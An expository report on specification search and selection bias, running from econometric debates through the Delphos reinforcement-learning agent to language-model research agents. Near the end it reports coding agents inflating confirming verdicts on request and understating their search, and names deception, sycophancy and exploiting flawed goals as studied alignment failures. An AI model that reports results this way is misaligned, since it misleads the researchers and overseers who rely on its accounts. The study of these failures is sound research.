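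Spanos (2000), in *Revisiting data mining*, tried to say which searches are legitimate, using the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test. A claim passes a severe test if it fits the data and if the procedure would very probably have produced a worse fit had the claim been false. Someone who shoots at a blank wall and then draws a target around the bullet hole will always get a perfect score, so the score is no evidence of skill. Trying out data series or variables until a favoured theory fits has the same defect.

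But using the same data twice is sometimes harmless. During the 1919 eclipse, astronomers photographed stars to test Einstein's prediction that gravity bends light. They suspected from one set of photographs that the sun's heat had distorted the telescope mirror, and they used the same photographs to check. Spanos accepts this reuse because the astronomers could reliably tell a distorted mirror from other causes. He likewise encourages analysts to test a model's assumptions on the data they used to build it.

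Spanos considers counting the attempts necessary but insufficient. An adjustment like Lovell's starts from each regression's reported p-values, which are wrong if the regression's assumptions fail. For example, two unrelated series that both rise over time can appear strongly correlated even if the analyst never searched. He also draws limited conclusions from Hoover and Perez because their simulated data satisfied the models' assumptions by design, which he considers very unlikely in practice.

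The two sides of this debate agree more than its tone suggests. A defence of data mining on VoxEU concedes that Lovell was right about picking the best-fitting regression, and that an investigator can run hundreds of regressions and report a favourite that the others contradict. They disagree about whether an analyst can ever write down a large model that is good enough to start from. Leamer noted that one data bank held 2,000 macroeconomic series but fewer than thirty annual observations, and that the list of possible causes has no natural end. Spanos would test the large model's assumptions and proceed if it passed. Leamer thought general tests of fit were useless here, since any model will fail them if the sample is large enough.

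Leamer's objection seems strongest when the aim is to estimate a causal effect, because a model can pass every test and still omit a common cause. It has less force for prediction, because the analyst can check the chosen model against new data. Many economists eventually avoided the dispute. According to *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics*, sensitivity analysis of the kind Leamer wanted had a healthy but modest influence, and better research designs, such as real and natural experiments, brought the larger change.

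### Fixing the analysis in advance

Preregistration fixes the analysis before the data arrive. The researcher writes down the hypothesis, the sample size, the rules for excluding data, and the exact test, then deposits the plan in a public registry that records the date. Readers can compare the finished paper with the plan and treat anything extra as exploratory. Leamer recommended a private version of this in 1983, advising researchers to ask, before looking at the data, what they would do if their favourite weight had the wrong sign. If a missing variable came to mind, they should include it from the start.

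The plan has to be specific to be of much use. Gelman and Loken describe a hypothetical study of how Democrats' and Republicans' scores on a maths test depend on whether its questions concern health care or the military. If the plan is only that "party and context will interact", the researchers can still choose what to do with independents, where to divide a seven-point scale of party identification, and whether to analyse men and women separately. A precise plan can still specify a bad model, and following it won't remove the bias caused by omitting a variable.

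Preregistration is also less convincing when the data already exist. Economists who study recessions share one historical record, and most of them know roughly what is in it before they write a plan. Some of the most valuable findings are unplanned. Researchers can still report these, but they need fresh data to confirm them.

### Running every defensible analysis

In a multiverse analysis, the researcher lists the reasonable options at each step, such as three ways to exclude participants and four sets of control variables, then runs every sensible combination and reports all the results. Steegen, Tuerlinckx, Gelman and Vanpaemel introduced the method in 2016 and applied it to the ovulation study. There were several defensible ways to estimate a woman's fertile days and to classify her relationship status, which together with other choices gave more than a hundred versions of the data. Some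 versions produced a significant result, but many did not.

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson developed a similar method, the specification curve, published in 2020. It plots the estimates from lowest to highest, with a panel underneath showing which choices produced each one. A reader can see, for example, whether all the large estimates depend on one unusual exclusion rule.

The specification curve also includes a joint test of all the specifications. In an experiment, the researcher shuffles the treatment labels, so that any true effect disappears, and reruns every specification on the shuffled data. Repeating this many times shows how large the median estimate, or the share of significant results, would be by chance. Each shuffled run uses the same overlapping specifications, so the test accounts for the correlation between their results. White's reality check, a test for the best of many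 forecasting models, uses resampling in a similar way.

Both methods resemble extreme bounds, but they use a finite list of specifications that someone might defend, and they show the whole distribution instead of only its ends. They share a weakness that critics found in Leamer's method, which is that someone has to decide what goes on the list. A researcher can make a fragile result look robust by including many near-copies of a favourable specification, or make a sound result look fragile by including many poor ones. The share of specifications that agree is therefore not the probability that the conclusion is true, and even when all of them agree, they can be wrong because they omit the same common cause.

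### Twenty-nine teams and one dataset

A multiverse analysis contains the choices that one team thought of. To see how much independent analysts would differ, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data in *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018) and asked them whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players.

The teams reported their answers as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means the odds of a red card are twice as high for dark-skinned players. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a significant effect in the expected direction and nine did not. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Neither their expertise nor their prior beliefs about the answer explained much of the variation.

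The full range somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because the two highest estimates were very imprecise. Some teams were also answering slightly different questions. For example, adjusting for a player's position changes which players the comparison treats as alike. But the teams still reached different conclusions, even though they had little reason to search for a significant result, since they knew their results would appear alongside everyone else's. Recruiting so many analysts is slow, though language-model agents now make this kind of study much cheaper.

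All 29 teams analysed the same data on players and referees, so their estimates differed because of how they analysed it, not because of sampling error. No single team's standard error would have included this variation. If only one team had done the study, readers could have seen an odds ratio near 1 or near 3 without knowing that an equally competent team would have reported the other.

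## A reinforcement-learning agent that specifies models: the Delphos case

An analyst working by hand may test a few dozen specifications, but a program like Delphos can test hundreds in half an hour. For one well-known travel survey, Nova and colleagues published the score of Delphos's winning model on both the training data and a held-out set. Comparing the two scores shows how much the search overstated the model's performance, but is not enough to fully explain why.

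Delphos specifies discrete choice models, which predict which of several options a person will choose. In the version it uses, the multinomial logit, each option has a utility V, such as

V = constant + a × travel time + b × cost

The probability of choosing an option is exp(V) for that option, divided by the sum of exp(V) over all available options. If the only options are a train with a utility V of −1 and a car with a V of −1.5, the model gives the train a probability of 62 percent. Specifying the model means deciding what goes into each V.

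### Earlier automated searches

Nova, van Cranenburgh and Hess (2023) point out in *Understanding the Decision-making Process of Discrete Choice Modellers* that choice modelling has a reputation as an art because it involves so many decisions. Rodrigues, Ortelli and colleagues (2019) observed that modellers spend much of their time looking for the "best" specification by trial and error, and proposed a Bayesian method that selects the relevant variables automatically. Others used search algorithms borrowed from engineering.

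Delphos's main rival is one of these, a variable neighbourhood search (VNS). Ortelli, Hillel and colleagues designed it in *Assisted specification of discrete choice models* (2021) to find a set of good models instead of a single winner. The set, known as a Pareto front, contains every model that no other model beats on both fit and number of parameters. The algorithm picks a model from the front at random, changes one decision, such as whether cost enters as a logarithm, and estimates the result. The new model is added to the front if it belongs there. After too many failures, the algorithm changes two decisions at a time, then three, and goes back to one after each success.

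VNS follows the same rules whatever results it gets, so it will keep trying logarithms of cost even if they repeatedly cause estimation to fail. Nova and colleagues wanted a program that learns from such failures, as a human modeller would. More recently, *Can large language models assist choice modelling?* (2025) gave language models a dataset and asked them to propose the best specification.

### How Delphos builds and scores a model

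Delphos starts each attempt, or episode, with an empty model. The state is a list of the variables chosen so far, with the curve, type of weight and personal characteristic attached to each. The agent can add a variable, change how an existing one enters the model, or end the episode. For example, it might add travel time, give it a separate weight for each mode, add cost, replace cost with its logarithm and then end the episode. The program blocks invalid actions, such as adding the same variable twice.

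Only after the agent terminates does a separate program estimate the model and return its log-likelihood and other results. These determine the reward. When the goal is a low AIC, the formula is

reward = (−2LL₀ − AIC) / (−2LL₀ − best AIC so far)

LL₀ is the log-likelihood when every available option has the same probability. A model that does no better than that gets a reward of 0, as does a model whose estimation fails to converge. The best model so far gets 1. The analyst can combine several goals in the reward and give 0 to models whose weights have an implausible sign, such as a positive weight on cost.

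Since the reward arrives at the end, Delphos spreads it back over the actions that led to it. With a discount factor of 0.9, a final reward of 0.8 would count as 0.8 for the last action, 0.72 for the one before and 0.65 for the one before that. A neural network called a deep Q-network learns from these rewards to estimate the value of each action in each state. The agent acts mostly at random at first, then later usually takes the action with the highest estimated value.

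### Where luck enters

In many reinforcement-learning problems, an agent that repeats a lucky action soon gets a worse result and lowers its estimate of that action's value. Delphos doesn't get that correction, because its dataset never changes and a specification has the same log-likelihood every time the agent tries it. Suppose age is related to train travel in the sample but not in the population. Models that include this link will tend to score slightly too well, and the agent will learn to include it.

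Rerunning the agent with a different random seed doesn't solve this, because the new run uses the same data. Nova and colleagues ran each simulated experiment with ten seeds and, on the simplest dataset, found that the rewards became more alike as training went on. This suggests that learning is stable, but the agent can learn the same quirk of the sample in all ten runs.

AIC doesn't correct for the search, and neither does the adjusted pseudo-R² that Delphos used on the simulated data, 1 − (LL − k)/LL₀, which ranks models exactly as AIC does. Scaling by the best score so far also leaves the ranking unchanged, but a model that scored well by chance can then become the standard for all later ones.

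Convergence is another filter that depends on the sample. A model with a separate weight for each age group may fail to converge if one group happens to contain very few train travellers, and then it can't be selected. The stopping rule also depends on the results. After a minimum number of episodes, training ends when the average reward has levelled off and no better model has appeared for a set number of episodes, so a lucky late improvement can prolong the search.

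Q-learning adds a winner's curse of its own. To estimate the value of an action, the network uses the target

target = reward + γ × highest estimated value among the next actions

where γ is the discount factor. If sixteen next actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent error of 0.05, the highest will be too high by 0.05 × 1.77, or about 0.09, on average. The target then passes most of this overestimate back to the previous action.

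Delphos calculates its targets with a second copy of the network that changes more slowly. This stabilizes training but doesn't remove the overestimation bias, because the same copy both picks the best action and estimates its value. A common remedy, double Q-learning, uses one network to pick the action and another to estimate its value. The bias can affect which models Delphos tries, but not the winning model's reported score, which comes from estimating the model itself.

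A modeller could also reward fit to the held-out data, which Nova and colleagues mention as a way to limit overfitting. Ortelli (2021) raises the same idea for VNS in the seminar slides *Assisted Specification of Discrete Choice Models*. But the held-out data would then be used to select the model, so the modeller would need a third sample to test the winner.

### Simulated data with a known answer

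Nova and colleagues first tested Delphos on three artificial datasets of 4,000 people each, for which they knew the true specification. On the two simpler datasets, the agent first proposed that specification after an average of about 1,460 and 1,630 episodes.

The third dataset allowed about 1.59 million specifications. Delphos tried around 3,900 of them and did not reliably find the true one. Its best adjusted pseudo-R² was 0.675, compared with about 0.677 for the true model, so thousands of attempts on this dataset did not produce a wrong model that scored higher than the true one.

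This is mildly reassuring, but the measure is too coarse to rule out inflation. If each person made one choice, the training set had 3,200 choices and LL₀ was about −3,516. A difference of 0.002 in adjusted pseudo-R² is then about 7 units of log-likelihood. One or two variables that fit noise by chance could add that much, and the selected model would still score no higher than the true model.

### The Swissmetro run

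The Swissmetro survey asked Swiss travellers to choose between the train, the car and a proposed underground magnetic railway. Each respondent made nine hypothetical choices. Delphos could use travel time, cost, frequency of service and seating, and could let their weights vary with any of seven personal characteristics.

Nova and colleagues calculated that this allowed 88,510,464 specifications. That number equals 9 × 56⁴, so they seem to have counted leaving a variable out eight times, once for each option for personal characteristics. Removing the duplicates leaves about 52 million. Delphos tried only 1,094, of which 446 converged, before the stopping rule ended the run after 34 minutes.

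The winner was the converged model with the lowest AIC on the training data. Nova and colleagues ran VNS on the same split and compared the two winners. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their results. If the held-out fifth of the data were as easy to predict as the training data, its log-likelihood would be a quarter of the training log-likelihood.

| | Delphos | VNS |
|---|---|---|
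| Running time (minutes) | 34 | 52 |
| Parameters in the winner | 40 | 36 |
| Training AIC | 7,427 | 7,633 |
| Training log-likelihood | −3,673 | −3,780 |
| Held-out log-likelihood | −1,006 | −1,080 |
| Held-out log-likelihood at the training rate | −918 | −945 |
| Shortfall | 88 | 135 |

The training score alone would have given a correct ranking but overstated the fit. On the training data, the Delphos model gave the chosen options a geometric mean probability of 51 percent, which fell to about 48 percent on the held-out data. Guessing equally among the available options would give about 36 percent on the training data, so the model kept most of its advantage over guessing.

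Delphos also kept its advantage over VNS on the held-out data. Its lead on the training data was 107 units, which would be about 27 on a sample a quarter as large, and its held-out lead was 74. This is good evidence that selection luck didn't create the lead. It is less clear that Delphos is the better search method, since each method was run once on one split, and VNS generally found better models in the range of about 6 to 12 parameters. The description of the VNS run is also inconsistent. In the text, its Pareto front ends at 22 parameters and an AIC of 7,643, but the comparison of winners lists 36 parameters and an AIC of 7,633.

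Some weights in the winning Delphos model look fragile. The weight on the logarithm of car cost is −46.4 for the youngest travellers and between −0.7 and −2.3 for the other four age groups. For people with an annual rail pass, all three travel-time weights are positive, which would imply that they prefer longer journeys, though none is clearly different from zero. Of the 40 estimates, 11 are within two standard errors of zero, and the standard errors don't account for the specification search.

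### Did the split keep each respondent's choices together?

The same person's choices tend to be similar, so the held-out test would be too easy if a respondent's nine choices were divided between the training and held-out sets. Nova and colleagues don't state how they split the data, but their numbers strongly suggest that they kept each respondent's choices together.

The full survey has 10,728 choices from 1,192 respondents, but the winning model was fitted to only 5,409 choices, far less than 80 percent. A commonly used extract of the survey explains the difference. Biogeme is a program that estimates choice models, and its tutorial *1a. Estimation of a multinomial logit model* uses 6,768 of the choices, nine from each of 752 respondents. Four-fifths of 752, rounded down, is 601 respondents, who made 5,409 choices. Splitting individual choices at 80 percent would have put about 5,414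 in the training set.

The value of LL₀ supports the same conclusion. The survey offered the car only to car owners, according to EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne. Equal guessing therefore adds ln(1/3) to LL₀ for each choice that offered the car and ln(1/2) for each of the others. The winner's LL₀ of −5,548.28 implies that 4,437 of the training choices offered the car, which is exactly nine choices for each of 493 respondents.

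If Nova and colleagues used this extract, the held-out set had 1,359 choices by 151 people. That is slightly more than a quarter the size of the training set, so the expected log-likelihood becomes −923 and the shortfall becomes 83.

### What could explain the shortfall

Overfitting the 40 parameters explains only about 10 units if all choices are independent. This is the usual one unit per parameter, divided by four because the held-out set is a quarter the size of the training set.

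But the choices aren't independent. Someone who dislikes trains may avoid them nine times, and the likelihood counts those choices as if nine separate people had made them. Suppose the influences of one person's choices on a weight have a pairwise correlation of 0.3. Overfitting is then 1 + 8 × 0.3 = 3.4 times as large, and the expected shortfall from the 40 parameters rises from 10 to 34. With a correlation of 1, it would be 90, more than the entire shortfall.

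Repeated choices also increase the role of luck in selection. If a useless variable describes the respondent, as age and income do, the same factor of 3.4 raises its chance of passing AIC from 16 to 44 percent. Delphos could choose from seven respondent characteristics and attach them to every variable.

The held-out sample may also have been harder to predict. The car is an option in 5,607 of the choices in the full extract, according to output from Biogeme (2017). This leaves 1,170 such choices in the held-out set, or 86 percent of that set, compared with 82 percent of the training set. Choices with three options are usually harder to predict than choices with two. Scaling the training score by LL₀ instead of by the number of choices gives an expected log-likelihood of about −938, which reduces the shortfall to 68.

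The 151 people may have been unusual in other ways. If the log-likelihood of a single choice has a standard deviation of 0.7, which seems plausible for this model, the total for 1,359 independent choices has a standard deviation of 26 units. A correlation of 0.3 between one person's choices would raise it to 48. An unlucky draw of respondents could therefore explain much of the shortfall.

Selection luck could account for anywhere from almost none of the remainder to a large part of it. If the choices were independent, luck and overfitting could explain all 88 units only if the search had about 350 effective parameters, nearly nine times the number in the winning model. That seems like a lot for 446 overlapping candidates, so repeated choices or a hard sample probably contributed. One split can't show how much each cause contributed, because they all lower the same number. If a model fixed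 in advance were scored on the same 151 people, the result would help show how hard they were to predict. The VNS winner is only a partial substitute, because a search selected it too.

### A longer search of the same survey

An earlier VNS run allows a clearer comparison because it scored several models on the same held-out data. Ortelli and colleagues used 10,710 choices from the Swissmetro survey and held out about a fifth. Their algorithm tried 4,768 specifications in 72 hours and ended with 58 models on its Pareto front. They then found the best model by each of AIC, BIC and held-out log-likelihood. The table adds the shortfall, calculated as before, and the part of it that the parameters would explain if all choices were independent.

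| Model chosen by | Parameters | Training log-likelihood | Held-out log-likelihood | Shortfall | Expected from parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 142 | −5,829 | −1,706 | 249 | 36 |
| BIC | 28 | −6,136 | −1,568 | 34 | 7 |
| Held-out score | 27 | −6,148 | −1,566 | 29 | 7 |

The AIC winner beat the BIC winner by 307 units on the training data but lost to it by 138 on the held-out data. A difficult held-out sample can't easily explain this reversal, because all three models were tested on the same choices and the two smaller ones fell short by only about 30 units. Most of the AIC winner's shortfall must come from overfitting, selection luck, or the way repeated choices magnify both. As in Cawley and Talbot's experiment, the search had gone far enough to pick a worse model.

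The third model's held-out score is the best of 58, so it is probably slightly inflated. This hardly matters here, because the BIC winner scored almost the same and was not selected using the held-out data.

Delphos's reward on this survey was also AIC, so the result is a warning about that reward. Delphos stopped at 40 parameters after a much shorter search, and many of its larger models failed to converge. Both may have protected it from the worst overfitting.

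Ortelli and colleagues also generated artificial choices from a model with 21 parameters. VNS kept finding models with a better fit, up to 176 parameters, although nearly all the improvement came before the 18th parameter. They concluded that models larger than the true one improved the fit only by capturing noise.

With more data, AIC did better. On a London dataset with 54,766 training choices, AIC and BIC both selected a model with 81 parameters, while the model that performed best on the following year's data had 62. The search also found a model with 41 parameters whose training log-likelihood was 540 units higher than an expert's model of the same size. A variable that fits by chance usually adds only a few units, so much of that lead is probably real. Ortelli nevertheless lists spurious correlations as one of the method's two major limitations, and as the reason it should never replace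 the analyst.

### A run without a held-out score

Nova and colleagues also tried Delphos on DECISIONS, a survey that included a two-week travel diary. In the reward, they gave a weight of 0.7 to fit and 0.3 to having few parameters. A model received no reward unless its coefficients on in-vehicle travel time and cost were both negative.

The sign rule uses knowledge from outside the data, which should help exclude some spurious models. But it can also exaggerate a weak effect of cost, because models pass only when the sample makes the estimate negative.

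In 81 minutes, the agent found 408 specifications that converged, out of 6.72 million possible ones. They had between 22 and 89 parameters, and their log-likelihoods ranged from −4,751 to −1,491. Nova and colleagues had set aside a fifth of this dataset too, but they report no held-out score in their discussion of the run. The winning specification fits the training data well and has the required signs, but readers can't tell how much worse it would fit new travellers. The Swissmetro shortfalls don't show how much to subtract either, since they ranged from 29 to 249 units.

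## How far language-model agents inflate what they select

Delphos could only combine options that its designers had listed, so they could count the possible specifications. A language-model agent that writes code isn't limited to a list. It can clean the data differently, invent a variable, switch to another kind of model or write a new training procedure. The N in the inflation formula has no obvious value, because nobody can list what the agent would have tried if the data had looked slightly different.

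Attempts are also cheap. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid about $4 an hour in model fees for each agent, compared with $150 an hour for each human researcher.

The agent also reads earlier scores before choosing what to try next, whereas the inflation formula assumes that the candidates were fixed before scoring. Like Delphos, it can therefore build on a lucky result. But it can also read error messages, individual failures and other agents' notes, so it can adapt to the sample in more detail.

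### Loops that keep whatever scores better

Hu and Tang studied a simple version of this search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions. In each round, the model received the current instructions, a task description and four questions it had answered wrongly, and wrote four new versions. The loop scored these on a fixed selection set and adopted the best one if it beat the current instructions. The tasks were to sort questions by the type of answer they call for (TREC), sort bank customers' messages by what the customer wants (Banking77) and solve school maths problems (GSM8K).

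Hu and Tang held out 600 questions for each task and wrote down their hypotheses before the main experiment. They then ran eight loops for each of four pairings of model and task, with selection sets of 16, 64 and 256 questions. The wrong answers that the model saw came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring.

With 16 selection questions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on the selection set than on the held-out questions, depending on the pairing. With 256, the difference was 1 to 5 points. The square-root rule predicts that sixteen times as many questions will cut the inflation to a quarter, or about 3 to 5 points. Inflation fell further than that in some pairings, perhaps because real differences between instructions also decide more of the comparisons when the set is larger.

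Selection scores could rise without real progress. On Banking77 with 16 questions, the selection score rose by 12.5 points on average while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, a drop within the noise.

In exploratory runs, Hu and Tang scored every candidate on held-out questions and found that most rewrites did harm. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4 to 39 percent of later ones improved on the current instruction. A loop that keeps running therefore has many chances to accept a harmful change by luck. A rewrite that lowers true accuracy by one standard error of the measured difference will still look like an improvement 16 percent of the time, and when it does, its measured gain will be too high by 1.53 standard errors on average. This happens even with one rewrite per round, because accepting only rewrites that score higher favors those whose scores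 were raised by chance.

Hu and Tang also tested a newer model that started from a good instruction, and GEPA, a published prompt optimizer that revises instructions after examining failures. The table shows their results with 16 selection questions, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Search | Task | Gain on selection set | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loop, good starting instruction | TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 |
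| Simple loop, good starting instruction | Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| GEPA, one-sentence start | TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA, one-sentence start | Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, one-sentence start | GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| GEPA, starting from its own best result | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| GEPA, starting from its own best result | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 |

About half of GEPA's measured gain was real when the starting point was poor and the task left room to improve, as on TREC, but almost none was real when the starting point was already good.

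A small selection set inflates the score, but it doesn't always produce a worse instruction. Within a budget of 2,250 evaluations, GEPA built a pool of 91 programs using 16 selection questions, but only 9 using 256. The held-out gains on TREC were nearly the same, at 18.5 and 19.0 points, so the extra search seems to have made up for the noisier scores. In the simple loops on TREC, which ran for the same number of rounds with either set, the larger set helped. It raised the smaller model's held-out gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but required sixteen times as many scoring evaluations.

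### Why stricter acceptance rules did not help

An obvious remedy is to demand stronger evidence before accepting a change. Hu and Tang tried three such rules. The first accepted a change only if the improvement was statistically significant. The second picked the best rewrite on half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. The third used pilot runs to estimate how large real improvements tend to be, shrank each measured gain accordingly, and accepted the change only if the result was still positive.

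None of these rules beat the simple one over whole runs. With 16 questions, the significance test reduced held-out gain on TREC by 7.4 and 12.3 points for the two models tested. The split-half rule and the shrinkage rule ended 1.6 and 2.1 points below the simple rule on average, but chance could explain differences that small.

With only 16 questions, a rewrite must correct at least five answers without spoiling any to pass the significance test at the 5 percent level. That is an improvement of at least 31 percentage points. Few real improvements are that large, so the test rejects most useful changes along with the lucky ones.

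The simple rule may also become stricter as the loop runs. Suppose an instruction with a true accuracy of 60 percent gets 12 of the 16 selection questions right, or 75 percent. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 65 percent must then get at least 13 right to replace it. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It would protect the loop from some harmful changes but also make it keep a lucky instruction and reject a better one.

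Their data are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. With 16 questions, the measured gains from changes that replaced an already selected instruction were too high by 5.2 points on average, while a model that assumed fresh questions every round predicted 9.7. Drawing new questions each round would prevent lock-in, but it did not raise the final gain in the one setting where they tried it.

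Correcting the reported gain was easier than improving the loop. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and a late one on 64 questions that the loop had never used. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a loop with 16 selection questions needs. The new scores removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still as large as many of the gains, so measuring a small improvement would take a few hundred questions.

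### Agents in machine-learning competitions

Hu and Tang's models only rewrote instructions. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that write whole programs for past contests on Kaggle, a website where entrants build predictive models and the organisers score them on a hidden test set. An agent has 24 hours to draft programs, check them by cross-validation on the training data, and repair or improve them. It then submits the program with the best validation score, and earns a medal if its test score would have placed high enough among the human entrants.

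Judged by its validation scores, one agent, AIDE, would have won more and more medals as the day went on, but its actual medal rate levelled off and even fell slightly.

Toledo and colleagues measured how much validation scores misled the agents by letting them search with those scores as usual, then picking the final program by its test score. This raised medal rates by 9 to 13 points according to their summary, or 9 to 11.6 according to their detailed results. Using test scores throughout the search as well raised medal rates by 9.4 to 16.6 points over normal practice, depending on the agent. Changing only the final choice achieved all of that gain for the two agents that explored more widely, and more than 60 percent of it for the two that always built on their best program so far. So the agents had often written a better program than the one they submitted, but selecting by validation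 score missed it.

These gains are an upper limit on what better selection could achieve. The same test score was used to pick the program and to decide whether it won a medal, so the result is itself subject to the winner's curse. As a remedy, Toledo and colleagues suggest submitting the three programs with the best validation scores and counting the best test result, but this has the same problem. It added about 10 points, some of which come from having three chances at a lucky score.

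They also removed AIDE's memory of its earlier attempts, and its medal rate hardly changed. Earlier scores still affected the search, because AIDE always tried to improve the best-scoring program. An agent can therefore build on a lucky result even without a memory of earlier attempts.

### Noisy scores or memorised data

Toledo and colleagues suspected that overfitting might be a fundamental limit on language-model agents. Several of the same researchers later tested this idea in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026). They argue instead that the decline over long searches came from noisy evaluation, not memorised data.

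In the earlier setup, each agent chose how to split the data and reported its own scores. Programs could therefore be scored on different splits, which gave an advantage to those with easier ones. The scoring code also had bugs. One bug gave a perfect score whatever the split, which prevented all later progress because no correctly scored program could beat it.

AIRA2 divides the labelled data once, before the search begins. The agents train on 80 percent. Another 10 percent forms a search set. Scores on this set guide the search, but the agents never see its labels. The last 10 percent is a validation set, which is used only to pick the final program. A separate program does all the scoring. The result is then measured on the contest's own test set.

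Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran the system with and without this arrangement on 30 contests. The table shows the agent's average percentile rank, roughly the share of human entrants it beat.

| Scoring | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents split the data and score themselves | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed splits, hidden labels, separate scoring | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Performance kept rising with the new arrangement, whereas two more days of searching without it brought no improvement. The gains calculated from the averages are 15.0 and 19.7 points, although the paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4.

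This comparison alone can't rule out memorisation, because the new arrangement changed several things at once. Stronger evidence comes from choosing the final program by its search score instead of its score on the untouched validation set. If the agents had been fitting quirks of the search set, programs chosen this way should have got worse on the test set as the search went on. They kept getting better, and choosing by validation score instead made only a marginal difference.

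This finding refines the winner's curse and is still an example of it, because a lucky split is a form of selection luck. When each program is scored on its own split, the scoring errors are partly independent, and the search can pick the luckiest program. A fixed split reduces that luck, as shared test items do. The experiment measured the quality of the chosen programs but not how far their search scores overstated it.

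The result may not hold for much smaller search sets, such as Hu and Tang's 16 questions, because a tenth of a contest's training data is usually far larger. It also may not hold for much longer searches. Hambardzumyan and colleagues accept that true overfitting could become a problem as agents get more computing power.

### The same estimates, a different verdict

In a contest, the test score determines which program is best. A social scientist also has to decide what a set of estimates means, which gives an agent another opportunity to select. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a hypothesis that 73 research teams had tested on the same data in an earlier study. Each agent did the task 20 times from scratch, choosing its own variables,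 sample and models.

Claude Code estimated an average of 52.9 specifications per run, compared with 17.9 for Codex and 15.9 for a sample of the human teams. Claude Code's written plans implied only about 20, so a reader who relied on them would have underestimated the search by more than half. Both agents' estimates were broadly similar to those of the human teams, and most were not clearly different from zero.

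Alizadeh and colleagues ran each agent another 20 times with an added instruction to explore defensible alternatives and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis".

| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, confirming | Codex, neutral | Codex, confirming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates that significantly support the hypothesis (percent) | 18.7 | 26.0 | 23.4 | 24.7 |
| Runs that conclude the hypothesis is supported | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

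The change in the estimates was within the noise for both agents, but Claude Code's verdicts nearly reversed. It could support the new verdicts without finding new evidence, because even with the neutral prompt a typical run contained about ten significant estimates in the expected direction.

Claude Code rarely lowered its standards openly. With the neutral prompt, half of its conclusions included a rule from its own plan, such as requiring at least four of six estimates to be negative and significant. With the confirming prompt, only two of 20 did. Twelve of the confirming-prompt plans contained no criterion for the verdict, and the agent found support in at least ten of those runs. The lack of a rule left the agent free to follow the instruction, but it was not enough on its own, since the agent found support in only two of the nine neutral runs without a rule.

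A milder prompt, which told the agents that they believed immigration reduces support for social policy, had little effect. Supportive verdicts rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, increases that could easily be chance. The large shift, which could not be detected from the estimates alone, therefore came from an explicit request to select, and it occurred in only one of the two agents.

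### Automated alignment researchers

Agents now also search for ways to make AI systems safer. In a study that Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked nine Claude agents to improve weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The problem stands in for humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the performance gap recovered:

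gap recovered = (trained model − weak model) / (ceiling − weak model)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than the weak model, and 1 means it reached its ceiling.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a task of judging which of two chat responses is better, and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 of it in five days, which took 800 agent-hours in total and cost about $18,000.

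The 0.97 is a score on a selection set. The agents could not see the test labels, but they could submit predictions and receive scores as often as they liked, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge made the test set "essentially" a validation set. The formula also magnifies noise. If the ceiling were 20 points of accuracy above the weak model, a chance gain of one point would add 0.05 to the score. Measuring how much of the 0.97 was inflation would require fresh chat data.

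Results on other tasks suggest that most of the improvement was real. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the winning method recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths and 0.47 on coding. The researchers could adjust the method's settings for each task but could not change the method itself. If luck had produced most of the chat score, the method would probably not have scored almost as high on maths.

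The drop to 0.47 on coding looks mainly like a failure to transfer. Selection luck on the chat data could have made the method look better than it was, but it would not explain why the method did so much better on maths than on coding. A second method scored 0.75 on maths and made the model worse on coding. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the second method's reliance on the strong model's initial guesses, which were much weaker for code.

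They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the full study, it had recovered 0.78 of the gap on chat and was not the winner, which had recovered 0.97. The trial therefore doesn't show how the winner would perform at production scale. Wen and colleagues think the trial failed because the model's initial preferences gave too weak a signal on the new data, which would also be a failure to transfer.

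### Held-out benchmarks and larger models

The second Anthropic study, from August 2026, had better safeguards against selection luck. Chen and colleagues gave teams of five Claude agents ten alignment failures to reduce, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each failure, the agents tried 44 to 221 ways of training a small open model. A method's score was the share of the gap to perfect performance that it closed, averaged over three to five benchmarks. The best methods scored from 26 percent for sycophancy to 96 percent for a model's tendency to exploit flawed goals.

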